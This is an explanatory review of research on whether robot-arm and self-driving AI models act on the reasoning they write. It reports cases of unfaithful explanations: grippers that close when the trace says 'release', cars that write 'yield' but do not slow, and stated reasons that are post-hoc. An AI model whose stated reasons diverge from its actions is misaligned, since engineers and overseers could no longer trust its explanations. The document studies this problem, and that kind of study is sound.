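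A robot's clumsiness can make its explanation look unfaithful. If it writes "Take the red mug" but knocks the mug over while reaching for it, the trace fails a consistency check even if the text determined where the hand went. Suppose a robot takes the blue mug in 75 of 100 ordinary trials and drops or misses it in the other 25. After a researcher changes the decision to "Take the red mug", the robot takes the red mug in 60 of 100 trials, the blue mug in 5 and neither in 35. Only the 5 trials with the blue mug suggest that the robot ignored the edit, and even some of those could be accidents. Counting all 40 trials in which it didn't take the red mug as unfaithful would overstate the problem, because the robot fails in 25 percent of ordinary trials and may miss the red mug more often because that mug is farther back.

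Recording which mug the hand first moves toward would help separate these cases. It would also reveal the opposite error, in which a robot ignores the edit, reaches for the blue mug and happens to grasp the red one.

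## Does a robot arm do what its written reasoning says?

Researchers have edited, replaced and removed the reasoning traces of robot arms to see whether the movements change. Much of this work builds on Embodied Chain-of-Thought, a method of training a VLA to write a trace before each movement. Zawalski, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Robotic Control via Embodied Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, introduced the method using OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters. Their policy always writes the same six parts in the same order. For an arm that has to put a mug on a tray, they might look like this:

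| Part of the trace | Possible content |
|---|---|
| Task | "Put a mug on the tray" |
| Plan | "Move to the mug, grasp it, move to the tray, release it" |
| Current subtask | "The gripper is empty, so move to the mug" |
| Next movement | "The blue mug is to the left of the gripper, so move left" |
| Gripper | Its position in the image |
| Objects | The name of each object and its position in the image |

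The policy then outputs the movement itself. Writing the trace raises the number of tokens per step from 7 to about 350.

Software generated the reasoning traces that the policy learned from and added them to existing recordings of people steering an arm by remote control. Vision models located the objects and the gripper, and a program turned the arm's motion over the next four steps into a stock phrase such as "move left". Google's Gemini 1.0 then received the instruction, a description of the scene and these phrases, and wrote the plan, the subtasks and a short explanation of each movement. Each explanation is therefore Gemini's guess at why the operator made a movement already described in its input. A policy trained on these explanations can learn to produce sensible-sounding reasons without learning to act on them.

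Training on the traces improved the policy. In trials on a real arm, it succeeded 66 percent of the time with one camera position and 64 percent with another, compared with 44 and 30 percent for the same model trained without traces. A version that wrote only about the task and its subtasks succeeded 48 percent of the time with both camera positions, so the parts of the traces about movements and positions accounted for much of the gain.

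The traces also exposed some errors. Instructed to pick up a screwdriver, the policy labeled a hammer as the screwdriver and reached for it. Zawalski and colleagues report that the traces often correlated strongly with the movements but warn that the policy could write one plan and carry out another.

Experiments also tested whether people could correct the arm through its written reasoning, or trace. On some of the hardest tasks, such as putting a mushroom in a tall cup, the policy controlling the arm succeeded 32 percent of the time on its own. In a new round of trials, a person could interrupt once with a remark such as "the cup is tall". ChatGPT rewrote the trace to fit the remark, and the policy used the new trace for the next five steps. Success rose to 80 percent. Two policies without traces, OpenVLA and the much larger RT-2-X, received the remarks through a rewritten instruction and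 improved less.

The remark could reach the arm only through the trace, so the large gain is good evidence that the text affected the movements. But the remark also gave the policy information it had missed or misread, so the test doesn't show how much the policy relies on a trace it writes itself from the same image it uses to move the arm.

### An arm with two conflicting texts

Trinh and colleagues studied that question with DeepThinkVLA, a policy with 2.9 billion parameters that writes a new trace for every ten steps of a simulated arm. The instruction and the trace both name the task's objects. The researchers changed these names in the instruction only, the trace only, both or neither, so that the two texts sometimes gave different goals. They ran 600 episodes across ten tasks in each of the four conditions.

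When the instruction was wrong and the trace was right, the policy wrote the trace itself. At each point, the software gave the policy the right instruction and the current image, kept the trace it wrote, and discarded the movement. The policy then generated a movement from the image, the wrong instruction and the right trace.

The table compares the results with what we would expect if the arm took its goal from only one of the two texts. The expected values are approximate because the wrong names differed between conditions.

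| Instruction | Trace | Expected if only the trace counts | Expected if only the instruction counts | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 97.3% | 97.3% | 97.3% |
| Right | Wrong | 11.5% | 97.3% | 76.5% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 11.5% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| Wrong | Right | 97.3% | 11.5% | 59.3% |

A wrong trace under a right instruction cost 20.8 percentage points. The effect of a right trace under a wrong instruction can be calculated as follows:

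loss when both texts are wrong: 97.3 − 11.5 = 85.8 points

recovered by a right trace: 59.3 − 11.5 = 47.8 points

share of the loss recovered: 47.8 / 85.8 ≈ 56%

The right trace raised success on all ten tasks, by amounts ranging from 10 points for putting a wine bottle on a rack to 86.7 points for turning on a stove. Success was still 38.0 points lower than when both texts were right. Before running this condition, the researchers had predicted a gap of 5 to 15 points, and they report that their prediction was false.

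The trace is a partial cause of what the arm does. In both conditions where the instruction and the trace disagree, the observed values fall between those in the third and fourth columns. The third column shows the values expected if the instruction affected the movement only through the trace (full mediation), and the fourth shows those expected if the trace had no effect.

The 56 percent is the share of lost success that returned on these ten tasks, not the trace's share of control over each movement. Starting from two right texts, a wrong trace alone caused a loss of 20.8 points, about 24 percent of the 85.8 points lost when both texts were wrong. The losses from one wrong text at a time add up to only 58.8 points (20.8 + 38.0), so each text can evidently make up for some of the errors in the other.

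Trinh and colleagues looked for the effect in tasks where only language determines the goal. They used LIBERO-Goal, one of four task groups in LIBERO, a common simulated test. All ten of its tasks take place in the same scene, with a stove, a cabinet, a bowl, a plate and other objects, so the image can't show whether the arm should turn on the stove or put the bowl on the plate. Once the instruction was wrong, the trace was the only input that named the right goal, so nothing else could have moved the arm back toward it.

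In the other three groups, the scene or the type of task reveals more of the goal. In one, every task is to put a bowl on a plate, and the words only indicate which of two identical bowls to take. In an earlier run with correct instructions, wrong traces lowered the score by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other groups. A home robot's trace would matter less when there is one mug on the counter than when there are two.

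Some of the remaining 38-point gap may come from the conflict between the two texts, or from a side effect of inserting a trace. The experiment also can't separate the benefit of adding a correct trace from the benefit of removing a wrong one, because no condition combined a wrong instruction with an empty trace. All the tests were run in simulation with one policy.

The changes also concerned only what the arm was supposed to act on, not the reason for acting on it. The results suggest that if DeepThinkVLA wrote "Take the blue mug because it is nearest", the words "blue mug" could influence the arm, but they don't show whether "because it is nearest" would.

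### When the instruction is enough

Another experiment with DeepThinkVLA seems to contradict these results. *When Reasoning Helps Action* tested the policy with right instructions throughout, on versions of the LIBERO tasks with different lighting, surfaces and surrounding objects. In one comparison, the researchers replaced the trace in the same 100 episodes:

| Trace | Success |
|---|---|
| The policy's own | 86% |
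| Correct | 89% |
| Own, with the objects' identities changed | 87% |
| Own, with the intended action reversed, such as "release" for "grasp" | 91% |
| Gibberish | 90% |
| None | 91% |

None of the results differed statistically significantly from those with the policy's own trace. A correct trace was no more useful than gibberish, and the arm did well with no trace.

Much of the apparent contradiction disappears if the policy uses whichever text identifies the goal, because it can then do without the trace when the instruction is correct. But changing object names lowered performance by 20.8 points in one experiment and had no measurable effect in the other. The choice of tasks may explain this difference. The losses in the earlier run by Trinh and colleagues average about 8 points across all four LIBERO groups, and a test with 100 episodes could miss an effect of up to about 10 points.

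The researchers also tried to improve the traces while the policy was writing them. A separate model estimated whether each unfinished trace would turn out correct and, if not, made better continuations more likely. Accuracy rose from 69.3 to 90.2 percent for statements about whether the gripper was holding something, and from 68.8 to 85.9 percent for statements about what to do next. Yet over 1,509 episodes, the success rate hardly changed, from 78.9 to 78.3 percent. 68 failures became successes, and 77 successes became failures.

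Editing the written reasoning had some effect on the gripper's commands, but the size of the effect did not depend on how relevant the edited words were to the movement. Replacing the reasoning with gibberish changed the commands in 22.2 percent of cases, and changing the objects' identities did so in 25.8 percent. Reversing the intended action, the edit that should matter most to the gripper, changed the commands in only 18.8 percent of cases, about as often as removing the reasoning.

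The gripper provides the clearest evidence of a mismatch. About four-fifths of the policy's original traces included an intention to grasp or release something. During the next ten steps, the fingers moved as described in 9.0 percent of these cases, moved the opposite way in 14.9 percent, and moved no more than 2 millimeters in the other 76.1 percent.

In many of the cases without movement, the trace may still have been accurate. For example, a trace could correctly end in "grasp the pot" even if the hand needs more than ten steps to reach the pot. Movements in the opposite direction are harder to reconcile with the trace. When the trace stated an intention to release an object, the gripper closed in 23.7 percent of cases and opened in only 8.7 percent. An owner who relied on "release the mug" to know when to take the mug would often have been misled.

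DeepThinkVLA's developers had tried to prevent this kind of mismatch. *DeepThinkVLA* (2025) argues that written reasoning is harmful or decorative unless a model meets two conditions. The first concerns how the model generates its text and movements, and the second is a causal link between the reasoning and the action. The developers tried to strengthen that link by rewarding the policy after it had learned from examples. The paper calls its causal analysis functional rather than mechanistic and leaves the internal mechanism to future work. The later results suggest that the link is weak whenever the instruction already identifies the goal. Improving a driving model's traces in the same way did change how it drove, so not all policies that write traces have this weakness.

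### Training with reasoning, acting without it

If an arm can succeed without its trace, the trace may have done most of its work during training. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025), in *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, tested three explanations for why Embodied Chain-of-Thought helps:

- Learning to write about objects and movements may improve how the model represents a scene internally.
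- The traces may make training easier by breaking the path from image to movement into smaller steps.
- The extra tokens may simply give the model more computation before it moves.

They trained several policies to isolate these effects. One first learned to write reasoning traces, then learned to output movements without them. Another learned both together, but some of its training examples omitted the reasoning so that the policy could also act without it. A third received traces as input during training but never learned to write them. Others had meaningless tokens in place of the reasoning.

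The researchers ran each policy for 13,500 simulated episodes, on 90 tasks in three versions. They then tried the most promising policies on a real arm.

| How the policy learned | Trace at run time? | Simulated arm | Real arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Movements only | No | 67.4% | 50.5% |
| Reasoning before every movement | Yes | 76.6% | 77.5% |
| Reasoning left out of some examples | No | 76.4% | 60.4% |
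| Reasoning first, movements later | No | 72.8% | 69.4% |
| Reasoning as input only | No | 70.3% | Not tested |
| Meaningless tokens | Meaningless tokens | 63.4–63.9% | Not tested |

In simulation, full reasoning raised success by 9.2 points. The policy trained with some of the reasoning left out gained 9.0 points, about 98 percent as much, without writing anything at run time. On the real arm, full reasoning raised success by 27.0 points. The policy trained with some of the reasoning left out kept 37 percent of that gain, and the policy that learned reasoning first, which also wrote nothing at run time, kept 70 percent. Each real-arm figure has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the order of these two policies is uncertain, but both did better than the policy trained only on movements.

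Meaningless tokens made the simulated arm perform worse, which counts against the idea that reasoning helps mainly by adding computation. The researchers used a small model with about 1 billion parameters, and a larger one might respond differently. Their results fit the first explanation best and give weaker support to the second.

Chen and colleagues suggest that the simulated tasks were narrow enough for the policy to absorb the reasoning. The plans and object names for a given task varied little, so writing them out added nothing. The real tasks were more varied. When the arm had to put an object on a plate or pot that stood unusually high, the policy that wrote out its reasoning succeeded 58.3 percent of the time, compared with 25.0 percent for the policy trained with some reasoning left out. The second policy sometimes hit the platform or the pot, and in other tasks it picked up the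 wrong object. Written reasoning may therefore guide an arm more in unfamiliar situations than in routine ones.

These results weaken the common argument that the trace must cause a robot's actions because adding reasoning improves its performance. If a robot fetches mugs more reliably after its developers add reasoning, the improvement could come from better internal representations that the robot would use even if it wrote nothing. Some traces in the study contained false statements even in successful episodes. Comparing separately trained policies can't show how the text affects any one of them. To find that out, researchers have to edit the trace of a single policy, as they did with DeepThinkVLA.

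Developers have a reason to leave the trace out, because writing it slows the robot. The policies that wrote no reasoning ran about three times as fast as the one with full reasoning, which made only 1 to 1.2 movements per second even on a data-center chip. A policy trained with some of the reasoning left out can also turn it on when needed. If the robot fetched the mug without writing a trace and wrote one only when the owner asked why, that trace would be a post-hoc explanation, even though it would look the same as one written beforehand.

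### When the plan is right and the movement is wrong

In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a version of π0, a VLA from Physical Intelligence, to write a plan, a list of completed steps and the next step. On familiar tasks in one of their tests, the text was right every time, and most failures happened because the arm did not carry it out. For example, the arm might grasp the cream cheese after the policy wrote that it would pick up the soup.

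The researchers did not retrain the policy. Their system, SEAL, checks possible movements against the text before the arm moves:

1. The policy writes the next step, such as "pick up the soup".
2. It generates ten different sequences of movements for that step. Each sequence continues until the policy signals that it is ready to write again.
3. Ten copies of the simulator carry out the sequences and show where each one would lead.
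4. As each sequence finishes, GPT-4o receives images of the start and the predicted result, along with the written step. It judges whether the result fulfills the step.
5. The arm carries out the first sequence that GPT-4o approves, and the policy writes the next step.

The table shows average success rates for the policy trained on the largest of three datasets:

| Test | Without SEAL | With SEAL |
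|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks | 89% | 97% |
| Reworded instructions | 86% | 95% |
| Different descriptions of the objects | 81% | 91% |
| Different surrounding objects | 91% | 98% |
| New combinations of familiar tasks | 38% | 53% |
| A new background and camera angle | 25% | 45% |

SEAL can only choose among the movements that the policy proposes. When the policy had trained on the smallest dataset, SEAL did not improve success on new combinations, which was 18 percent without it and 16 percent with it. GPT-4o also made mistakes, especially when one object hid another or when it had to judge whether the gripper was touching an object.

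Checking ten sequences instead of one raised the average computing time per movement step from 147 to 347 milliseconds. A single GPT-4o query took 7 to 10 seconds, although the queries ran in the background. The larger obstacle for a home robot is predicting what each sequence would do. All the tests were in simulation, where the copies could predict outcomes almost perfectly. After GPT-4o approved a sequence, the software set every copy to the state that sequence had reached. A real robot would need a learned model of its surroundings or a detailed digital copy of them, and errors in either could make a bad movement look good. A real arm would therefore probably achieve smaller gains than those in the table.

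Wu and colleagues describe the problem as a lack of "embodied CoT faithfulness", where CoT stands for chain of thought. They use faithfulness to mean that the outcome described in the text matches what the arm then does. For explanations, faithfulness means that the text accurately describes the process that produced the action. An arm can meet either standard without meeting the other. If it writes "take the blue mug" and knocks the mug over, it has failed to carry out its plan, even if the plan determined where it reached. It may also write those words and take the mug successfully, but only because it always takes blue mugs, whatever the text says.

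SEAL gives the written step some influence over the arm. If someone changed "take the blue mug" to "take the red mug", GPT-4o should reject the sequences that end with the blue one. But that influence comes from an outside check, which covers only the intended result. If the policy wrote "take the blue mug because it is nearest", SEAL would check whether the hand ended up with the blue mug, so an arm that took it would pass even if the stated reason were false.

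### Reasons tied to the next movement

*ARC*, the October 2026 paper whose findings on attention came up earlier, tries to make the reasons themselves useful for control. Each trace has seven parts: the current state, why it matters, what follows from it, the effect the robot should produce, the next action, what to avoid and how far the task has progressed. For the mug, the trace might state that the gripper is empty, that the robot must hold the mug before it can carry it, and that the next action is to close the fingers around the handle. A VLM wrote such traces for about 75,000 existing recordings of a robot arm, so no new recordings were needed.

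Training on good traces alone was not enough. When the researchers gave the VLA π0.5 a conflicting trace for the same image, its predicted movements changed little. They therefore replaced about 5 percent of the training traces with ones that contradicted the recorded movement, and penalized the policy if it still predicted something close to that movement. In simplified notation, the penalty for one example is

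penalty = max(0, m − d)²

where d is the average difference between the predicted and recorded movements and m is the smallest difference that avoids a penalty. If m is 0.3 and the policy's prediction differs from the recording by only 0.1, the penalty is 0.2², or 0.04. At a difference of 0.3 or more, it is zero.

This penalty teaches the policy to respond to a contradictory trace, but not necessarily to follow it. Suppose the recording shows the hand going to the blue mug and the altered trace names the red one. Moving toward the red mug avoids the penalty, but so does moving toward the kettle, because the formula measures only the distance from the recorded movement. The policy must learn from the unaltered examples which movement fits which text. A larger model, Cosmos3-Nano-Policy, already predicted different movements for conflicting traces without the penalty, and adding it brought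 no measurable gain.

On a set of 120 simulated tasks, π0.5's success rate rose from 28.0 to 45.3 percent and Cosmos3-Nano-Policy's from 36.8 to 48.8 percent. The project page for *ARC* reports a larger rise for π0.5, from 9.5 to 91.7 percent, on real-robot tasks that required reasoning or many steps.

However, a separate VLM with 35 billion parameters wrote the traces in these tests, using the instruction and the current camera images, because the policies' built-in language components were less reliable at it. In one recorded episode, the VLM updated the trace about once per second while the arm received 15 commands per second. The arrangement resembles a planner directing a policy. The trace may give the VLM's reasons for a step, but the policy that moves the hand only receives them. Some of the improvement may also come from the VLM, which can work out steps that the instruction doesn't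 state.

The main results of *ARC* measure success. The conflicting traces are a limited test of cause and effect, since they show whether the text can change a predicted movement. The attention measurements are weaker evidence. The researchers also trained separate policies with different parts of the trace and found that the causal account and the next action worked best together. That shows which content is useful for training, but a policy trained on all seven parts might still rely mostly on the line that names the next action. To find out whether it also uses the reason, researchers would have to change only the reason while the robot is working and see whether the arm moves differently.

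## Do self-driving systems act for the reasons they state?

Some driving models write a reason, such as "slow down for the pedestrian in the crosswalk", before they output a path for the car. Stated reasons are easier to test in driving than in household work. Most driving decisions come from a short list, such as stopping, yielding or changing lanes. Researchers can also measure the distance between two paths in meters, and companies have recorded vast amounts of driving. The stakes are also higher, because engineers, and perhaps courts, may use a car's stated reasons to work out why it crashed.

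### From commentary to a reason for every path

Wayve, a British self-driving company, built two early systems that comment on driving. LINGO-1, from 2023, learned from drivers who described their actions aloud as they drove. It could comment on a drive and answer questions about it, but it did not control the car, so its words could not affect what the car did. LINGO-2, from 2024, produced both a commentary and a path for the car, and Wayve tested it on public roads.

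The chip company NVIDIA publishes a widely used family of open models that do both. NVIDIA's *LLM Info* (2026), last updated in August, lists three models in the family: Alpamayo 1 Nano, 1.5 Nano and 2 Super. The independent tests so far cover the two older models, which researchers usually call Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5.

NVIDIA's Alpamayo 2 Super has 34 billion parameters and takes images from up to seven cameras. NVIDIA promises decisions that developers can "inspect, validate and trust", and its developer guide says the written reasons help to diagnose whether a failure began in perception, reasoning or the choice of path. The reasons can only help in this way if the path depends on the reasoning, and the published scores don't test whether it does. The reasoning score measures how good the text is on recorded scenes. GPT-5.5, a general model with no connection to the car's steering,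 scored 0.502, higher than Alpamayo 2 Super at 0.433 and Alpamayo 1.5 at 0.414.

An Alpamayo model can generate a path that doesn't depend on the reason it writes. A VLM first writes the reason, and then a smaller network called the action expert generates the path. According to *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026), the action expert has access to everything the VLM has processed, including the camera images, the car's recent motion and the written reason. If the images show a pedestrian in the road, the action expert can slow the car regardless of the written reason.

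### Where the reasons come from

NVIDIA's technical paper *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes how the company labeled 700,000 video segments with reasons, which it calls Chains of Causation. It wanted to avoid three faults in earlier datasets: vague advice such as "be cautious", irrelevant details such as sunny weather, and causes that appeared only after the driver had acted. Human labelers follow this procedure:

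1. Find the moment of decision, usually about half a second before the car changes its behavior.
2. Watch only the two seconds before that moment and mark whatever could have influenced the driver, such as a traffic light or a cyclist.
3. Watch the next six seconds and choose what the driver did from a fixed list of seven decisions about speed and eight about steering.
4. Write a reason for the decision that mentions only causes marked in step 2, along with the route or traffic rules where they matter.

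People checked or wrote only about a tenth of the labels. Models such as GPT-5 produced the rest, using the video and the car's recorded motion. Alpamayo 2 Super can now write labels too, and by default it receives the car's later path. In all these cases, the labeler already knows what the driver did and infers why. The labels are therefore post-hoc explanations of human driving, just as Gemini's reasons were post-hoc explanations of the robot arms' movements.

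Some of the labels also depend on convention. If a car stops behind another car at a red light, labelers following the rules name the car ahead as the cause, because it is more immediate than the light. But the driver would have stopped for the light anyway. A model that learns this rule may cite the car ahead even though removing that car from the image might not change the path.

Training on these reasons improved driving. In 75 difficult simulated scenes, the car left the road in 11 percent of runs, compared with 17 percent for a version trained only on paths. As with robot arms, this gain does not show that the text guides the path.

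### Rewarding agreement between reason and path

After this first stage of training, the model often planned a path that didn't match what it wrote. For example, it would write that the car should first stop at a stop sign and then accelerate, but the path it planned ended halfway. NVIDIA therefore added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model makes several attempts at each scene and learns to favor the kinds that earn high rewards.

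One reward is for the quality of the reason, which a separate reasoning model scores from 0 to 5 by comparing it with the label. Another is for agreement between the text and the path. Software converts the path into simple maneuvers, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and a set of rules extracts the intended maneuver from the text. The driving model earns 1 point if the two match in both speed and steering, and 0 if they don't or if the rules can't interpret the text.

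NVIDIA tested combinations of rewards on a small, 0.5-billion-parameter version of the model. Path error is the average distance from the human driver's path.

| Training | Path error | Quality of reason (0–5) | Agreement of reason and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeled examples only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| + reward for reasons | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reward for agreement | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
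| + reward for safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

As the second row shows, rewarding only good reasons made the text much better but made it match the car's path less well, so judging a car by how sensible its explanations sound can be misleading. Adding a reward for agreement between text and path fixed this, but that reward only checks whether the car makes the maneuver the text describes. If the model writes "slow down for the pedestrian" and the car slows down, the model gets the reward even if a parked truck was the real cause.

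### Better driving without better reasons

Foutter and colleagues, one of whom also works at NVIDIA, examined whether Alpamayo's reasons improve along with its driving. They used 200 recorded scenes to compare the model before and after reinforcement learning. An annotator saw the camera image and the reason each version gave, and judged whether the two reasons differed in substance and whether each fit the scene. The researchers then checked which version's path was more accurate, separately for steering and for distance along the road.

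Steering improved most reliably in scenes where the new reason was better than the old one. But it also tended to improve where neither reason fit the scene, and even where the annotator preferred the old reason. When the two reasons were similar, accuracy along the road improved about equally whether or not they fit the scene. The older version did better in only one group of scenes, where the reasons had changed but neither fit.

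These results show that a more accurate path is poor evidence of a better reason. They are weaker evidence that the path ignores the text, because a path can improve in ways that no short reason describes. "Stop for the red light" doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a model that followed its text perfectly could still learn to brake more like a human driver without changing the text. Some of the groups were also small, and nobody edited the text to see whether the path would change.

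### A critic for each step

The researchers then built a planner and tried to make its reasoning more consistent. The planner writes a description of the scene, a reason and a decision, followed by 24 points that set the car's path for the next six seconds. To score the results, they trained Pinocchio, a critic model that judges another model's output. It checks each of the five pairs that make up trace consistency, for example by judging whether the path carries out the decision.

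The critic needed examples of both good and bad traces. The researchers collected 40,000, in four equal groups:

- reasons that Google's Gemini had written for recorded drives
- the planner's own output
- traces in which software had replaced one part with the same part from another scene
- traces into which Gemini had inserted a subtle contradiction, for example by changing a crossing vehicle in the description to a parked one

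Gemini 3.1 Pro then labeled each pair in each trace as consistent or inconsistent. Four people labeled 100 of the traces to check Gemini's labels. Excluding ties, Gemini agreed with the majority in 87 to 95 percent of cases, depending on the pair. The people often disagreed with each other, particularly about whether a description matched the image. On that question, their average kappa was only 0.475, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Gemini's average kappa with individual people was about the same, at 0.500.

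Pinocchio is a 4-billion-parameter VLM trained on these labels. On 250 new examples, its accuracy was 87 percent, with consistent and inconsistent cases weighted equally. It was best at judging whether the decision followed from the reason (94 percent) and worst at judging whether the reason was well supported (78 percent).

During reinforcement learning, the planner made 16 attempts at each scene, and each attempt earned

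reward = −(path error) + ln P₁ + ln P₂ + ln P₃ + ln P₄ + ln P₅ + format

P₁ to P₅ are the probabilities that Pinocchio assigns to "consistent" for the five pairs. The format term is 1 for output in the right layout and −10 otherwise. The logarithms penalize a single clear contradiction heavily. If all five probabilities are 0.9, their logarithms add up to 5 × ln 0.9, or about −0.5. If one drops to 0.01, the total falls to about −5.0, a drop equal to the penalty for 4.5 meters of extra path error.

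The researchers trained other planners from the same starting point with different rewards. They rewarded one only for an accurate path. For another, a general VLM set the reward by comparing the planner's output with a reference answer, much as in NVIDIA's reward for reasons. The table shows results on about 20,000 recorded scenes from Germany, whereas all the training scenes came from the United States.

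| | Labeled examples only | Path reward | Judge of reasons | Pinocchio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path error | 6.12 m | 4.17 m | 4.28 m | 4.32 m |
| Description fits the image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 76.9% | 69.2% |
| Reason is supported | 68.5% | 72.7% | 89.9% | 86.4% |
| Decision fits the reason | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.4% | 97.3% |
| Path fits the decision | 60.1% | 73.6% | 78.3% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the reason | 43.2% | 59.1% | 64.8% | 71.1% |
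| **All five** | **27.7%** | **43.4%** | **57.5%** | **61.4%** |

Pinocchio produced the most traces without any contradiction, and its path error was only about 15 centimeters larger than that of the planner rewarded for accuracy alone. The reason and the decision given in the text almost never conflicted. In most failures, the text didn't match the image or the path.

Rewarding accurate paths also raised full consistency from 27.7 to 43.4 percent, although the training did not reward the stated reasons. Part of this gain probably comes from better driving, since a more skilled planner is more likely to carry out what it wrote.

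### Where the contradictions fall

If the five kinds of failure were independent of each other, the share of fully consistent traces would be the product of the five separate rates. For Pinocchio that is

0.692 × 0.864 × 0.973 × 0.825 × 0.711 ≈ 0.34

The actual share of traces without a failure is 61.4 percent, so failures cluster in the same traces. In 30.8 percent of traces, the description didn't fit the image, and only 7.8 percent had an accurate description but a failure somewhere else. When a planner misdescribes the road, its path usually contradicts its stated reason as well.

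The clustering also explains Pinocchio's lead over the judge of reasons. The failures in each column add up to 93.5 per 100 traces for Pinocchio and 92.7 for the judge. The planner trained with Pinocchio therefore made about as many errors, but they fell in fewer traces. That helps an engineer who wants to discard bad traces, though a reduction in errors would have been a bigger improvement.

The errors may cluster because some scenes are difficult, and a planner that misinterprets a junction could get everything else wrong too. The clustering may also come from the grading, since Gemini judged all five pairs in a single response and one obvious error might have led it to grade the others more strictly.

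Foutter and colleagues formally define the second check as a comparison between the reason and the written description, but for the grading, Gemini was instructed to ignore the description and compare the reason with the camera image. The scores therefore don't show whether the reason follows from what the planner had just written about the scene.

The bigger problem is that Gemini was involved in almost every stage. After seeing the path, it wrote the reasons the planner learned from. It also labeled the examples for the critic and graded the results. A planner trained with Pinocchio may have partly learned what Gemini accepts. The researchers acknowledge that errors in Gemini's judgments carry over into the reward.

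Another of their rewards more directly targeted the text's influence on the path. The planner received it when its own text made its path more probable than text for a different maneuver did. Full consistency was 43.9 percent with this reward, hardly more than the 43.4 percent from rewarding accuracy alone. The consistency scores measure agreement, so they can't show whether this planner relied more on its text.

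### Hazards painted into the road

A planner that reasons well should notice something unusual and respond to it. To test this, the researchers took 66 of the German scenes and used an image model to add one hazard to each, such as a fire on the road, a vehicle driving the wrong way or a fallen cyclist. Gemini, which was not told what the hazard was, compared each planner's reasons and paths before and after the change. It scored the reason, the path and the fit between them from 0 to 2, and only a 2 counted as a success.

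The counts below follow from the published percentages, which for Alpamayo 1.5 fit 65 scored scenes rather than 66.

| Planner | Reason responds to the hazard | Path responds to the hazard | Reason, path and hazard fit together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinocchio | 12 of 66 | 21 of 66 | 5 of 66 (7.6%) |
| Path reward | 11 of 66 | 16 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
| Judge of reasons | 6 of 66 | 14 of 66 | 3 of 66 (4.5%) |
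| Alpamayo 1.5 | 11 of 65 | 10 of 65 | 3 of 65 (4.6%) |

Foutter and colleagues describe the result in the last column as a 1.6-fold improvement over Alpamayo, but the difference is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance. The low numbers for every planner are the more reliable finding. In one scene with a painted cyclist, Alpamayo 1.5 wrote that it would yield but steered without slowing down. The planner rewarded for path accuracy wrote that it should slow down but sped up.

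The planner trained with Pinocchio changed its path appropriately in 21 scenes, but in at least 16 of those the stated reason did not fully match the path. We would expect this if the image can affect the path without going through the text. In such a case, an engineer who saw the car brake and read the trace would find the wrong reason or no reason for it.

None of the planners had trained on AI-generated images, and the researchers treat the test as a rough indication. The comparison with Alpamayo may be unfair, because Alpamayo takes images from several cameras but the hazard was added to a single forward view. The scenes were also recordings, so errors could not build up as they would on the road.

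### Editing the reason, blanking the cameras

A survey of reasoning in driving models, *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), calls for tests that intervene on the written reasoning. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues ran such tests at KAIST, a Korean university, and reported them in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026). They studied Alpamayo-R1, Alpamayo 1.5 and two models from other developers, AutoVLA and ORION.

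They let each model write its reason, changed the text, and had the model generate a new path from the same images. Because any change of wording might shift the path a little, they also reworded each reason without changing its meaning and subtracted that effect:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after rewording

The effect is the average distance the path moves when the decision is reversed, minus the average distance it moves when the decision is only reworded. If those distances are 0.8 and 0.2 meters, the effect is 0.6 meters. For comparison, the researchers also measured how far the path moved when they blanked the cameras. The table gives the average shifts in meters for the three models tested on 349 recorded driving events.

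| Change | AutoVLA | Alpamayo-R1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reason deleted | 0.67 | 0.22 | Under 0.01 |
| Reason replaced with dots | 0.44 | 0.03 | 0.10 |
| Decision rewritten, such as "right" to "left" | 0.26 | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Decision negated with a fixed template | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Decision taken from another scene | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.48 |
| Cameras blanked | 2.58 | 3.24 | 3.28 |

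AutoVLA needed some text in the usual place, but what the text said mattered much less. ORION, tested on other scenes, showed a similar pattern, and changing its stated decision had no more effect than rewording it. In contrast, Alpamayo 1.5's path hardly changed when its stated reason was removed, but a wrong decision in the text moved the path by about half a meter or more. Similarly, the robot-arm policy DeepThinkVLA could work without its text, but wrong text could still cause errors.

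Alpamayo-R1 and 1.5 share a design, but only the released version of 1.5 had gone through reinforcement learning. That training may have made 1.5's path more responsive to the text, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the link between reasoning and action is weak, since the most effective edit moved Alpamayo 1.5 only about a fifth as far as blanking the cameras did. That comparison is harsh because blanking the cameras removes the car's view of the road, while a car told to pass a truck on the left instead of the right may only need to move a meter or two sideways. Rewriting the decision moved the path's endpoint 2.1 meters on average, which could be a large part of the intended change in some scenes. But the measure counts movement in any direction, so it can't show how often the car did what the new text stated.

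In a smaller experiment, reported in *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) gave Alpamayo 1.5 reasons that called for contradictory behavior, but its path stayed the same. They tested only one scene, so the result shows that the model can ignore its text, but not how often it does.

In the main test, 13 models answered 7,285 questions about causes in driving scenes, such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. Accuracy on these questions was almost unrelated to accuracy in predicting paths (a correlation of −0.1). Alpamayo 1.5 had the fourth-lowest path error but answered only 36.9 percent of the questions correctly, less than the 45.8 percent expected from guessing. Its score may be low partly because answers in the wrong format counted as errors.

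### Left in words, right on the road

Manalu and colleagues also edited the images to erase the object that a model had cited, such as a stopped truck, and had the model write a new reason and path. The models never treated the erased object as still present in their new reasons, which is good evidence that the text depends on the image. But the paths did not always change when the reasons did. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5 had written that it would move right around a truck. With the truck erased, it wrote that it would move left because of another vehicle, but its path stayed about the same.

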